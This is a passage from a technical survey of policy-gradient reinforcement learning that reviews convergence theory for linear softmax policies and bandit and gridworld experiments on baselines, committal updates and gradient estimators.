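| Few parameters limit the fitting of noise | Yes, while features are far fewer than independent returns | Mostly beside the point when every update uses new episodes |
| The learning problem stays the same during training | No, because the policy changes | No, because each batch comes from a new policy |
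| The model is safe from narrow starting states and irrelevant observations | No | No |

Both arguments apply fully when an experimenter freezes the policy, collects many independent episodes and fits a small linear critic to the returns. When the policy is learning, the experimenter has to check for plateaus by starting training from several values of θ, and check whether training was too narrow by testing the agent on starting states and observations it has not seen.

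## Convergence theory for linear softmax policies

Expected return is not concave, so a proof that policy gradient finds the best linear softmax policy must rely on another property. Theorists looked for this property first in the critic, then in how closely the features fit the true values, and most recently in how the features order the actions.

### Compatible critics

Once fitted by least squares, the compatible critic of Sutton and colleagues, f = w·∇log π, leaves an error that is orthogonal to the score:

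E[(Q − f) ∇log π] = 0, and therefore E[f ∇log π] = E[Q ∇log π]

The right-hand side is the policy gradient. The critic can misjudge every single action value and the gradient is still exact.

With unbiased gradient estimates and suitably shrinking step sizes, the agent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This does not guarantee that it reaches the best policy, because the gradient is also almost zero when a softmax policy puts almost all its probability on a wrong action.

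The critic is harder to fit for a deep policy. The score has one entry for every policy parameter, so w must have as many weights as the policy: 8 for Santana's linear CartPole policy, 4,610 for the neural policy with two hidden layers, and billions for a large language model. A unique fit for the neural policy would take at least 4,610 independent samples, more than nine full CartPole episodes. The critic's inputs also change with the policy. In the linear case only the average feature vector shifts, but in a deep network every update changes the whole gradient that the critic takes as input.

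Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, faced this problem with deterministic policies, which output one continuous action such as a set of joint torques. They argued that the standard compatible critic depends on the internal structure of the policy network and that backpropagation cannot update the critic's weights. Their alternative uses three networks, one each for the value, the gradient of the value and the policy. By treating each unit of the policy network as a separate actor, they proved that this alternative is compatible if the networks consist of linear and rectified linear units. Some deep policies can therefore have a compatible critic, but not the simple one that a linear test bed uses.

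### Optimisation error plus approximation error

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) first studied how close the agent gets to the best policy when policies are tabular and gradients are exact. They proved that the ordinary softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy, but gave no bound on the time. The natural policy gradient comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)² ε) updates, however many states there are. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 100, and 20,000 updates are enough to come within 1 of the best.

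For linear softmax policies, they bounded the gap after T updates of the natural policy gradient. With two actions, and leaving out constants, the bound is

gap ≤ √((κ ε_stat + D ε_approx) / (1 − γ)³) + 1/((1 − γ)√T)

The last term is the optimisation error, which vanishes with more updates. ε_stat is the error from fitting values to a finite sample, which vanishes with more data. ε_approx is the approximation error, here the smallest average squared error possible when representing the values with the features. The factor κ measures how well the training states cover the directions in feature space that matter for the best policy. D is the largest ratio, across states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there. If training starts equally often in each of 1,000 states and the best policy spends half its time in one of them, D is 500.

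The approximation term vanishes only if the features are perfect, and it can be very large. With γ = 0.99, perfect coverage (D = 1) and unlimited data, the bound falls below 1 only if the average squared error is under 10⁻⁶, which means a typical error under 0.001 on values of up to 100.

The bound also depends on the least-squares regression in each natural policy gradient update, because the approximation error is the error of that regression. The ordinary policy gradient has no such regression, and Agarwal and colleagues left open whether it finds the best policy even when the features represent the rewards exactly.

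### Two bandits with nearly equal errors

In *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, first presented at a conference in 2023, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued that approximation error is the wrong quantity to look at. Lin and colleagues later extended the argument and corrected one of its theorems. Both papers use bandits, where the approximation error is the smallest distance between the true reward vector and any score vector the features can produce.

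Their Example 2 is the four-action bandit from the previous section, in which gradient ascent can get stuck on the action with reward 8. Their Example 1 swaps the feature vectors of the actions with rewards 8 and 7, and gradient ascent then always reaches the action with reward 9.

| Reward | Example 1: features | Least-squares fit | Score at w = (−1, −1) | Example 2: features | Least-squares fit | Score at w = (−1, −1) |
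|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, −2) | 4.4 | 2 | (0, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | 1 | (0, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| 7 | (0, 1) | −2.2 | −1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | (2, 0) | 1.6 | −2 | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 |

In Example 1, the best-fitting weights are (0.8, −2.2), which miss the four rewards by 4.6, 8.8, 9.2 and 4.4. The approximation error is the square root of the sum of the squared misses, √202.6, or about 14.23. In Example 2, the best weights are (1, −2), the misses are 5, 10, 8 and 4, and the approximation error is √205, or about 14.32. Every policy in either bandit is within 3 of the best expected reward, so a bound that adds an error of about 14 is useless.

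Some weights rank the actions by reward in the first bandit, but none do in the second. In Example 1, w = (−1, −1) gives the actions scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, in order of decreasing reward. In Example 2, scoring the action with reward 9 above the one with reward 8 requires −2w₂ > w₂, so w₂ must be negative. Scoring the action with reward 7 above the one with reward 6 requires −w₁ > 2w₁, so w₁ must be negative too. But then the action with reward 7 has a positive score, −w₁, and ranks above the action with reward 8, whose score, w₂, is negative.

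The near-equality of the two approximation errors, 14.23 and 14.32, is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a constant to every reward changes the approximation error but not the exact softmax policy gradient. These features cannot represent a constant, so nearly all of the error comes from the average reward of 7.5. Allowing a constant in the fit reduces the errors to 0.32 for the bandit that always converges and 1.58 for the other.

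### Failure with zero error

This objection does not apply to Examples 3 and 4, because their features represent the rewards exactly. Each has three actions, and w = (1.5, 1) reproduces all the rewards in both examples.

| | Best action | Middle action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 3: reward | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Example 3: features | (8, 0) | (4, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Example 4: reward | 12 | 8 | 4 |
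| Example 4: features | (8, 0) | (2, 5) | (2, 1) |

In Examples 3 and 4, Lin and colleagues started gradient ascent at θ = (−3, −1.2), where the policy in each example takes the worst action more than 99% of the time. Gradient ascent reached the best action in Example 3 but got stuck on the middle one in Example 4.

The reason lies in the features. At first, gradient ascent mainly shifts probability from the worst action to the middle one, so it moves θ roughly along the difference between their feature vectors. In Example 3 that difference is (2, 2), and adding it to θ raises the best action's score the most, by 16, compared with 12 for the middle action and 4 for the worst. In Example 4 the difference is (0, 4), which raises the middle action's score by 20 and the worst one's by 4 but leaves the best one's unchanged, so the best action falls further behind even the worst. Its score can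 rise only if the first component of θ rises, and that component rises in proportion to the best action's probability. This probability starts at about 5 in 100 million and then shrinks so fast that the component's later increases add up to very little.

Mei and colleagues had already settled the open question by using a similar three-action bandit to show that the ordinary policy gradient can fail even with zero approximation error. Example 1 shows that it can also succeed when the error is not zero.

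### Conditions on the features

Lin and colleagues proved that two conditions together guarantee convergence to the best action in a three-action bandit with distinct rewards. Some weight vector must put the actions in the right order, and the features must satisfy

(φ₂ − φ₃)·(φ₁ − φ₃) > 0

where the subscripts rank the actions from best to worst. A step from the worst action towards the middle one must also raise the best action relative to the worst. The product is 12 in Example 3 and −4 in Example 4.

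The proof is by contradiction. With a small enough learning rate, expected reward rises at every step, and the order condition then forces the policy to concentrate on a single action. This cannot be the worst action, since the initial policy already earns more than the worst action's reward. Suppose it is the middle one. The inequality makes the ratio of the best action's probability to the worst action's grow at every step, and Lin and colleagues show that it grows without limit. Eventually almost all the probability outside the middle action is on the best action, so expected reward exceeds the middle action's reward. Since expected reward never falls, it cannot then converge to the middle action's reward, which contradicts the assumption.

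For more actions, the inequality becomes a family of inequalities. If action i is better than both j and k, then (φ_i − φ_j)·(φ₁ − φ_k) must not be negative, and it must be strictly positive if i is the best action or if j and k are the same. This means that learning to raise the probability of i relative to j must not lower the probability of the best action relative to k. One-hot features always satisfy these conditions.

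These conditions depend only on the order of the rewards, not their size. In Example 1, the best reward could rise from 9 to 100 and gradient ascent would still converge, given a smaller learning rate. The approximation error would rise from 0.32 to 29, even when the fit includes a constant term.

The inequalities replace a simpler condition that Mei and colleagues had proposed, under which each action's feature vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other action's vector. A counterexample later showed that this condition and correct ordering do not guarantee success together. Correct ordering is also not always necessary. Mei and colleagues built a six-action bandit in which no weights order the actions correctly, yet gradient ascent reached the best action from the starting point they tried. The exact conditions under which the ordinary policy gradient succeeds remain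 unknown.

### Rates and learning rates

The theorems above assume exact gradients. Lin and colleagues also analysed the more realistic case in which the agent samples one action per update and sees a noisy reward. Under the same conditions on the features, and with a small enough constant learning rate, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1. The expected gap after T updates is at most

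C/(μT), with 1/μ = E[1/p_min²]

where p_min is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training, and C depends on the learning rate, the rewards and the features. This is an O(1/T) rate, the same as for tabular policies, provided that the expectation is finite. But Lin and colleagues call it a "pseudo-rate", because μ depends on the course of training itself. If the best action's probability dips to 1 in 10,000 in every run, 1/μ is 100 million.

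The permitted learning rate is also hard to set in practice, because it depends on the differences between the true rewards, which the agent does not know. In a second result, Lin and colleagues therefore proved that the sampled method converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant learning rate, however large. Expected reward may now oscillate or plateau for a while. After some point in training, the average gap shrinks at a rate of O(ln T/T), but the theorem does not bound how late that point comes.

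In simulations, convergence can be slow even on a tiny problem. Mei and colleagues started Example 1 at θ = (6, 8), where the policy takes the worst action about 98% of the time and the best action less than once in a trillion. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.2, they ran the ordinary policy gradient for 8.5 million updates to show it climbing to the best action. They needed only 85 updates to show the same for the natural policy gradient.

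### A separate condition for the natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient is easier to analyse in this setting. In the version that Mei and colleagues study, every update adds the same vector to θ, namely the least-squares weights for the rewards multiplied by the learning rate. Each action's score therefore changes by a fixed amount per update, in proportion to its fitted reward, and the policy concentrates on the action with the highest fitted reward. Mei and colleagues proved that the method converges to the best action from every starting point if and only if the least-squares fit ranks that action first, regardless of how it orders the others.

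The fits in the table above rank the best action highest in both Example 1 and Example 2, so the natural policy gradient converges to it exponentially fast, even where the ordinary policy gradient can get stuck. In Example 1, with a learning rate of 0.2, each update multiplies the odds of the best action against the second-ranked action by exp(0.2 × (4.4 − 1.6)), or about 1.75.

The opposite can also happen. If the actions with rewards 9 and 8 swap feature vectors in Example 1, the fitted rewards become −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2. The natural policy gradient then settles on the action with reward 8, while the ordinary one finds the best action. The approximation error is 14.56, close to the errors in the other two cases, so it can't be used to predict which method will find the best action.

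The method fails partly because this version fits the raw rewards and weights all actions equally. Kakade's original instead uses the Fisher matrix of the current policy, which weights actions by their probabilities and centres the features. Subtracting 7.5 from every reward changes the fitted values to 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 and −1.8, and the method then succeeds.

### Exponentially slow convergence

A guarantee of eventual convergence can be worthless in practice, as Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, demonstrated. They chose conditions that favour the learner. The policy is tabular, so there is no approximation error. The gradients are exact, the initial policy picks all actions equally often, training starts equally often in every state, and no state has more than three actions. They nevertheless constructed decision processes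 with S states in which the ordinary policy gradient with learning rate η needs at least

(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, with c₁ and c₂ positive constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter.

The construction is a chain of key states in which the right choice in one state depends on what the agent has already learned in others. Until the agent learns to act well in those other states, the best action looks worse than its alternatives, and gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability. By the time the action starts to look good, its probability is so small that the gradient has almost vanished. The number of updates needed to learn a key state is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed for the state two places before it. If one state takes a million updates,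 the state two places later takes at least about a billion, and the state four places later at least about 30 trillion.

These worst cases require enormous numbers of states. The theorem applies when S is at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a trillion times that constant for γ = 0.99. It does not predict such delays for CartPole, but it shows that the factor 1/μ in an O(1/T) rate can make convergence almost arbitrarily slow, even with good features. The natural policy gradient avoids this problem when gradients are exact, since its 2/((1 − γ)² ε) bound does not depend on the number of states.

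### Entropy regularisation

One remedy for vanishing gradients is to penalise policies that become too certain. In *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) add a penalty of τ times the divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy. Earlier work had shown that such a penalty speeds up convergence for tabular policies. Chen et al. extended the result to linear softmax policies with continuous states and actions, and proved that the gap shrinks like exp(−Ct) over training time t. This is called linear convergence because the logarithm of the gap falls linearly with t.

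The proof starts from a formula for the gradient of the penalised cost:

∇V = (τ/(1 − γ)) F (θ − θ̂)

where F is the Fisher matrix averaged over the states that the policy visits, and θ̂ is the parameter vector that represents the current policy's own action values, divided by −τ because the paper minimises costs. The gradient can vanish only if θ equals θ̂, which happens at the optimum, or if F becomes singular, which happens when the policy saturates. With suitable features the penalty grows without limit as θ grows. Gradient descent never increases the penalised cost, so θ has to stay within a bounded region, where F stays safely invertible. Trigonometric features are suitable, but the piecewise-linear "hat" functions common in numerical analysis are not.

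The theorem assumes that the features represent the action values of every policy exactly, apart from a term that depends only on the state, that the gradients are exact, and that the steps are infinitely small. The constant C depends on the starting parameters. The penalty also changes the optimal policy. In a two-action bandit with rewards 1 and 0 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy takes the better action 99.995% of the time when τ = 0.1, but only 73% of the time when τ = 1.

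Chen and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how Lin and colleagues' ordering conditions would apply to problems with many states. A shared parameter vector would have to order the actions correctly in every state, while the action values change with the policy.

### Noisy gradients in the linear-quadratic regulator

Convergence does not always require exact gradients. In *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Li and Xie (2026) studied updates that each use only a few interactions with the system, which makes the gradient estimates noisy. They proved that the optimality gap falls at a rate of O(1/T) with high probability. Earlier results for such updates held only with a fixed probability, or on average under the assumption that the controller stays stable throughout training.

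Stability is the main difficulty, since a single bad update can produce a controller that lets the state grow without limit, making the cost infinite. Li and Xie assume a stable initial controller. They then analyze a modified gap that equals the true gap as long as no earlier step has gone wrong. They show that the modified gap stays small with high probability and conclude that the true gap does too.

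Their policy is a deterministic linear controller, not a softmax. The linear-quadratic regulator satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which means that the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed positive multiple of the optimality gap, so there are no plateaus far from the optimum. Softmax policies violate this inequality. In the two-action bandit, the gap is 1 − p and the squared gradient is p²(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the better action. The ratio of the squared gradient to the gap is p²(1 − p), which goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Li and Xie's proof would cover any problem that satisfies the inequality and has a locally smooth objective, so it does not cover the softmax bandit.

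### An optimistic actor-critic and its Atari test

The analyses so far either assume that training already covers the important states or use a single state, where coverage is not an issue. Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, drop the coverage assumption and have the agent explore. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so the action values of every policy are also linear in those features.

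The critic in their algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it overestimates the value of actions the agent has little data on, so the agent tries them. It does this by adding random noise to its gradient steps, repeating the fit several times and taking the highest estimate. The actor computes the scores that a natural policy gradient step would produce, then fits a linear softmax policy to them by regression on a small, well-chosen set of state-action pairs. Earlier methods of this type had no separate policy parameters and computed the policy from accumulated critic estimates, so choosing an action took a lot of computation.

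To come within ε of the best policy, the algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε⁴ if it learns only from fresh data, and as 1/ε² if it also reuses old data. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as many episodes in the first case and 4 times as many in the second. Both bounds also add an approximation error from the regression step, which more data does not remove. The bound of Agarwal and colleagues adds approximation error in the same way. This is consistent with the bandit examples, because an upper bound can include a term that does not affect the actual outcome.

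In a random problem with 15 states and 5 actions, within about 100 episodes the linear softmax actor caught up with a variant that stored all past critics, and it reached the same final return. Lin and colleagues then tested a modified version on Atari games, with convolutional networks for both actor and critic. They computed values forwards for a discounted problem instead of backwards from a fixed final step, used a variant of the noisy critic update based on the Adam optimiser, and replaced the well-chosen state-action pairs with recent data from the current policy. They also used a single critic sample instead of the maximum over several noisy estimates.

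After 10 million steps, with five runs per method, the algorithm did about as well as or better than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. In most of the games, a version that reused old data matched or beat DQN, a standard method that learns action values with a deep network. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because Lin and colleagues searched over three of its settings but ran PPO and DQN with recommended or default ones. The result is evidence that the actor's regression objective works with deep networks, but it doesn't test the theorem. The proof uses the linearity of the scores to extend a good fit on a few state-action pairs to all the others, whereas a convolutional network can fit the recent data well and still be far off elsewhere.

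### Assumptions that fail in deep networks

| Result | Main assumptions | What fails in a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible critic | Critic linear in the score; exact least-squares fit | The exact fit, since the critic has as many weights as the policy and its inputs keep changing |
| Agarwal and colleagues, bound for linear softmax policies | Fixed features; small fitting error; training states that cover those of the best policy | Fixed features; often coverage too |
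| Mei and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, ordering conditions | One state; distinct rewards; fixed features that meet the conditions; exact gradients in some theorems | One state, fixed features and exact gradients |
| Li and colleagues, exponential time | Tabular policy; exact gradients; specially built problem | All three, so the result neither predicts nor rules out similar delays |
| Chen and colleagues, entropy regularisation | Fixed features that represent all action values; exact gradients; infinitely small steps | All of them |
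| Li and Xie, linear-quadratic regulator | Linear system and controller; stable start; no plateaus | The linear controller; nobody has shown that plateaus are absent |
| Lin and colleagues, optimistic actor-critic | Linear Markov decision process; fixed features; accurate regression on scores | Fixed features and linear scores |

Exact gradients are the easiest of these assumptions to drop. Lin and colleagues dropped it for bandits, and Li and Xie dropped it for the linear-quadratic regulator. Allowing many states is harder because an update in one state changes the action probabilities in others, and no one has yet extended the ordering conditions to that case.

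The assumption of fixed features is the hardest to replace in a deep network. Gradients of the network's outputs take the place of the vectors φ in the inequalities of Lin and colleagues, and they stay nearly constant only if the network stays close to its linearised version. For a fixed set of features, a linear programme can check whether any weights put the actions in the right order. An experimenter could run the same check on the last-layer features of a deep policy at any point in training, but the result might change in either direction within a few updates, as the network learns different features.

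## Small-scale experiments that isolate gradient variance

Most convergence proofs for linear softmax policies assume exact gradients, but an agent that learns by trial has only a noisy estimate. Differences in variance, the usual explanation for why one estimate works better than another, did not fully account for the results in small problems where researchers could compute the variance or hold it fixed. Agents with equally noisy estimates learned very differently, and sometimes the agent with the noisier estimate did better.

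### Variance as a penalty on progress

Suppose an agent takes one step of size α along an unbiased gradient estimate g, and the objective J is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. A standard result in optimisation theory then bounds the expected improvement:

E[J(new θ)] − J(θ) ≥ (α − Lα²/2) ‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2) Var[g]

The first term is the gain that an exact gradient guarantees, and the second is a penalty for noise. The penalty grows with the square of the step size, so a noisy gradient forces the agent to take smaller steps. With the best step size, the guaranteed gain is

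‖∇J‖⁴ / (2L (‖∇J‖² + Var[g]))

In the two-action bandit with rewards 1 and 0, the squared gradient and the variance of the REINFORCE gradient estimate without a baseline are both 0.0625 at θ = 0, so noise halves the guaranteed gain there.

The bound covers only a single step. In reinforcement learning, each step also changes the policy that collects the next sample, so a bad step can cause harm that the bound does not account for.

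### The minimum-variance baseline

For one sampled action, the gradient estimate with baseline b is (R − b)∇log π, and its variance is

E[(R − b)² ‖∇log π‖²] − ‖∇J‖²

Only the first term depends on b. Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum-variance baseline:

b* = E[R ‖∇log π‖²] / E[‖∇log π‖²]

This is an average of the return that gives more weight to actions whose score vectors have larger norms, whereas the value V is the plain average. The same derivation works for the natural policy gradient if the score is first multiplied by the inverse Fisher matrix.

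In the two-action bandit, b* is 1 − p and V is p, where p is the probability of the better action. The two are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9, when the agent has nearly solved the problem, b* is 0.1 and V is 0.9. The worse action is now rare and has the longer score vector, so b* is close to that action's reward of 0. Chung and colleagues point out that V typically rises above b* during training, which makes V an optimistic baseline.

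Using a baseline b instead of the minimum-variance baseline b* adds (b − b*)² E[‖∇log π‖²] to the variance. The baselines b* + e and b* − e therefore have equal variance at any given policy, and the single-step bound is the same for both. Chung and colleagues recomputed b* as the policy changed, so they knew the variances matched without estimating them.

### Committal updates

Their main example is a bandit with three arms and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy is tabular, the agent follows a sampled natural gradient with step size 0.025, and e is 1/2. The starting parameters are 0, 3 and 5, so the agent begins by pulling the best arm 0.6% of the time, the second-best 12% and the worst 88%.

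For a tabular softmax policy, the sampled natural gradient changes only the parameter of the arm that the agent pulled:

θ_a ← θ_a + α (r(a) − b) / π(a)

If the baseline is below the pulled arm's reward, that arm becomes more likely, even if a better one exists. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal, because the agent then tends to pull the same arm again, which makes it even more likely. With a high baseline, most pulls make the pulled arm less likely, so the agent keeps trying the others.

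With the low baseline, b* − 1/2, policies quickly settled on a single arm, and in many of 40 runs it was the wrong one. With b* + 1/2, every run reached the best arm. Some runs with b* failed to reach it. Every run with the value baseline reached it, but so slowly that Chung and colleagues trained those policies for twice as many steps.

These differences depend on the set-up. When all three arms started equally likely, b* and the value both performed very well, and only the low baseline still produced failures. Small step sizes also weakened the effect.

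A bandit with two arms and rewards 1 and 0 shows how an agent can get stuck on the worse arm. Chung and colleagues fixed the baseline at −1, which is equivalent to using no baseline with rewards of 2 and 1, so every pull makes the pulled arm more likely. Suppose the arms start out equally likely and the step size is 1. If the agent pulls the worse arm first, the better arm's probability falls from 50% to 12%, and a second such pull lowers it to 4%. The chance that the agent pulls the worse arm forever is about 41%. The step sizes in the experiment gave lower rates. The share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose from 5% at the smallest step size to 14% and 22% at the larger ones. Larger steps also made the policy settle sooner.

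For the same bandit, Chung and colleagues proved that with a baseline of b* + e, the agent can settle on the worse arm if e is below −1, but converges in probability to the better arm if e is between −1 and 1. For e of 1 or more, they proved only that θ eventually exceeds any given level, not that it stays above it. The sign of e therefore changes the outcome only when the baseline is far from b*.

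With two arms, the ordinary policy gradient is less sensitive to the choice of baseline. Its variance is bounded because its update does not divide by π(a), and with suitably shrinking step sizes it converges to the better arm for any bounded baseline. But in simulations with a negative baseline, it could stay near the worse arm for a long time.

### When the noisier baseline is safer

Chung and colleagues also proved that lower variance can be worse. In the three-armed bandit, the minimum-variance baseline can lead the natural policy gradient to a suboptimal arm, while a baseline with higher variance reaches the best arm with probability 1. The second baseline can be any number between the two highest rewards, such as 0.85. When the three arms are equally likely, the updates are:

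| Arm pulled | Change in its parameter, baseline b* = 0.57 | Change in its parameter, baseline 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | +1.30α | +0.45α |
| Reward 0.7 | +0.40α | −0.45α |
| Reward 0 | −1.70α | −2.55α |
| Variance of the estimate | 0.53 | 1.01 |

With a baseline of 0.85, the best arm gains probability at every step, because pulling it raises its parameter and pulling any other arm lowers that arm's parameter. With b*, pulling the second-best arm raises that arm's parameter. Repeated pulls also lower b* from 0.57 towards 0.5, so the arm's reward of 0.7 stays above the baseline. The parameter therefore rises by at least a fixed amount with each pull, the probability of the other arms shrinks exponentially, and the agent may never try them again.

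The theorem proves only that this can happen. At a step size of 0.025, the chance of pulling the second-best arm at every step from a uniform start is below 1 in 10⁸⁰. The failures in the simulations came from less extreme sequences and a much worse starting policy. The better baseline is also impractical, since choosing it requires knowing the approximate rewards of the two best arms. The theorem is useful as a counterexample to the general claim that reducing variance makes learning more reliable.

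### A gridworld with exact action values

To test whether the effect persists in problems with many states, Chung and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room. The two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contains a goal worth 1, which is still the best after discounting. They computed the exact action values by dynamic programming for every update, so there was no critic error and the only noise came from which states and actions the agent visited.

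They averaged 50 runs for each baseline and measured the policy's entropy, which is high when the agent chooses almost at random and zero when it always takes the same action. With low baselines, entropy fell faster and the agent often ended up with a poor policy. At e = −1, the average return was zero because the agent never reached any goal within the time limit. High baselines gave better returns and more random policies, but those policies did not reach the optimum.

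With the ordinary policy gradient in the same gridworld, the sign of e made little difference. Chung and colleagues suspected that the cause was the size of the perturbation, because the difference between an action's value and b* ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1 even within one episode. A constant e can be much larger than these differences. When they scaled e to match them, the higher baseline again produced more random policies, but this time it reduced the return. They say the contrast between the two gradients is not fully understood. The gridworld results therefore support the claim that baselines affect more than variance, but they don't show that higher baselines are better in general.

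A smaller gridworld had a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a distant one worth 1. The ordinary policy gradient found the distant goal more often with higher baselines. These baselines were constants, so gradient variance differed between them, and Chung and colleagues warn that a large enough baseline raises variance and hurts performance.

### Why the value baseline works

Chung and colleagues' simulations left open whether the value baseline always succeeds. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) proved that, for tabular policies, the sampled natural policy gradient converges to the best policy with probability 1 when it uses the true value as baseline and suitable step sizes. The gap between the policy's value and the best policy's value shrinks at a rate of O(1/t). Without a baseline, the same method can fail whenever all rewards are positive.

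Lower variance cannot explain this, because the variance grows without limit under both baselines as the policy approaches certainty. In a two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0, when the better arm's probability is 1 in 10,000, the natural gradient has a variance of about 40,000 with a baseline of −1 and about 10,000 with the value as baseline. Standard convergence proofs require a fixed upper limit on the variance, which neither baseline provides.

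Mei, Chung and colleagues instead looked at how fast a policy commits. Suppose an agent happens to draw the same suboptimal action t times in a row. Without a baseline, each draw adds at least a fixed amount to the action's parameter, so the probability of all other actions shrinks exponentially in t. With the value baseline, the additions become smaller as the policy concentrates, because V approaches the reward of the action that dominates it. For rewards between 0 and 1,

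r(a) − V ≤ 1 − π(a)

The parameter then grows only like log t, and the probability of trying something else falls no faster than 1/t.

This 1/t rate is just slow enough to keep the agent exploring. If the probability of trying another action at step t is 1/t, the chance of trying none between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 is 0.1%, and it goes to zero as training continues. If the probability is 1/t², that chance is 99.9%, and the agent may never explore again. Once the agent tries a better action often enough, V rises above the dominant action's reward, and further draws of the dominant action reduce its probability.

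The analysis agrees with the earlier one that the direction and size of the updates matter more than their variance, and that committal updates cause the failures. It also identifies the exact speed limit and proves convergence for the baseline that people use in practice. The proof extends to problems with many states if the agent has exact action values and training can start in any state. Mei, Chung and colleagues conclude that controlling the aggressiveness of updates is both necessary and sufficient for convergence. This holds for agents that sample from their own current policy, since other ways of sampling can prevent the same failures.

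The claim that unbounded variance is harmless is weaker when rewards are noisy, because the proof then uses a step size proportional to π(a), the probability of the sampled action. This cancels the division by π(a) that makes the natural gradient's variance unbounded. The claim is better supported when the observed rewards or action values are exact, because the proof then allows a constant step size.

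Convergence can still take very long. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The best action's reward was always either −2.03 or 3.97, and the agent started with 88% of its probability on the second-best action. The agent took about 8 million updates to leave the plateau. The convergence rate contains a constant that depends on the lowest probability the best action reaches during training, much like the constant in the O(1/T) rate for linear softmax bandits.

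### Noise that helps an agent escape saturation

*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, by Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, studies agents that have already committed to a bad action, whereas the experiments above all concern how to avoid committing to one. Bad luck, poor starting parameters or a change in the environment can leave a softmax policy saturated, with nearly all its probability on the wrong action and almost no gradient to shift it away.

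For a bandit with a tabular policy, the usual gradient estimate after action A and reward R is

(R − b)(e_A − π)

where e_A is the vector with a 1 for action A and 0 elsewhere, and π is the vector of action probabilities. Garg and colleagues proposed dropping the second vector:

(R − b) e_A

The two estimates differ by (R − b)π, which has expected value (V − b)π, so they have the same expected value if b equals V. For a linear softmax policy, the change means multiplying the advantage by the chosen action's feature vector without first subtracting the policy's average feature vector.

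The usual and alternate estimates behave very differently when the policy is saturated. Consider three arms with mean rewards 0, 0 and 1 and starting parameters 10, 0 and 0, so that the agent pulls the first arm 99.99% of the time. The usual estimate multiplies the noise in the reward by 1 − π(a), or about 0.00009, before adding it to the first arm's parameter, so the parameter barely changes. The alternate estimate adds the noise at full strength, so the parameter drifts randomly until the other arms become likely enough for the agent to try them. When the policy is saturated on the best arm, the same drift does little harm, because a gradient moves the policy back as soon as it drifts away.

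Garg and colleagues ran this bandit for 1,000 steps, with 150 runs per setting. From a uniform start, all the methods did about equally well. From the saturated start, only the alternate estimate learned. Even the exact gradient, which has no variance, failed. Without noise in the rewards, every method failed from the saturated start, which is good evidence that the noise had helped the alternate estimate learn.

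A wrong baseline helps or hurts in a second way. With b above every reward, the alternate estimate lowers the parameter of whichever arm the agent pulls, which pushes the policy towards

π(a) ∝ 1 / (b − r(a))

For rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline of 4, these probabilities are 18%, 27% and 55%. The policy becomes more random but still favours the best arm. This effect fades as the agent learns an accurate baseline. A baseline below every reward has the opposite effect, and the policy saturates early. In experiments with a starting baseline of −4, the alternate estimate did worse than the usual one even from a uniform start. Baselines have a similar but much weaker effect on the usual estimate, as Chung and colleagues had found.

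In the next test, agents with a tabular policy used REINFORCE to learn a chain of five states with a reward only at the right-hand end. When the initial policy favoured moving left, the alternate estimate with a learned baseline did far better than everything else. With the true values as the baseline, it did only slightly better than the usual estimate. Most of its benefit in the chain therefore seems to have come from the temporary error in the learned baseline, and less from the noise.

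Garg and colleagues then tested tile-coded features with an actor-critic agent that updates at every step. In MountainCar, the agent drives a weak car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-link arm. Halfway through training, they swapped the left and right actions, so that a well-trained policy suddenly became a bad one. Each result averages 50 runs. In MountainCar, with the step sizes that had worked best before the swap, the agent using the alternate estimate recovered and the agent using the usual one did not. They attribute the recovery to the critic, which still predicted a return of about −200 after the swap, while the agent was earning much less. They argue that this optimistic prediction pushed the policy back towards random behaviour. The policy's entropy fits this account, since it jumped at the swap for the alternate estimate but not for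 the usual one. The alternate estimate's advantage was smaller in Acrobot.

They also tried a small neural policy on a task called DotReacher. The alternate estimate was still as good or better, but the difference was "less pronounced". The smaller advantage could come from the task, the network or both, because they had not used DotReacher for the tile-coded policies.

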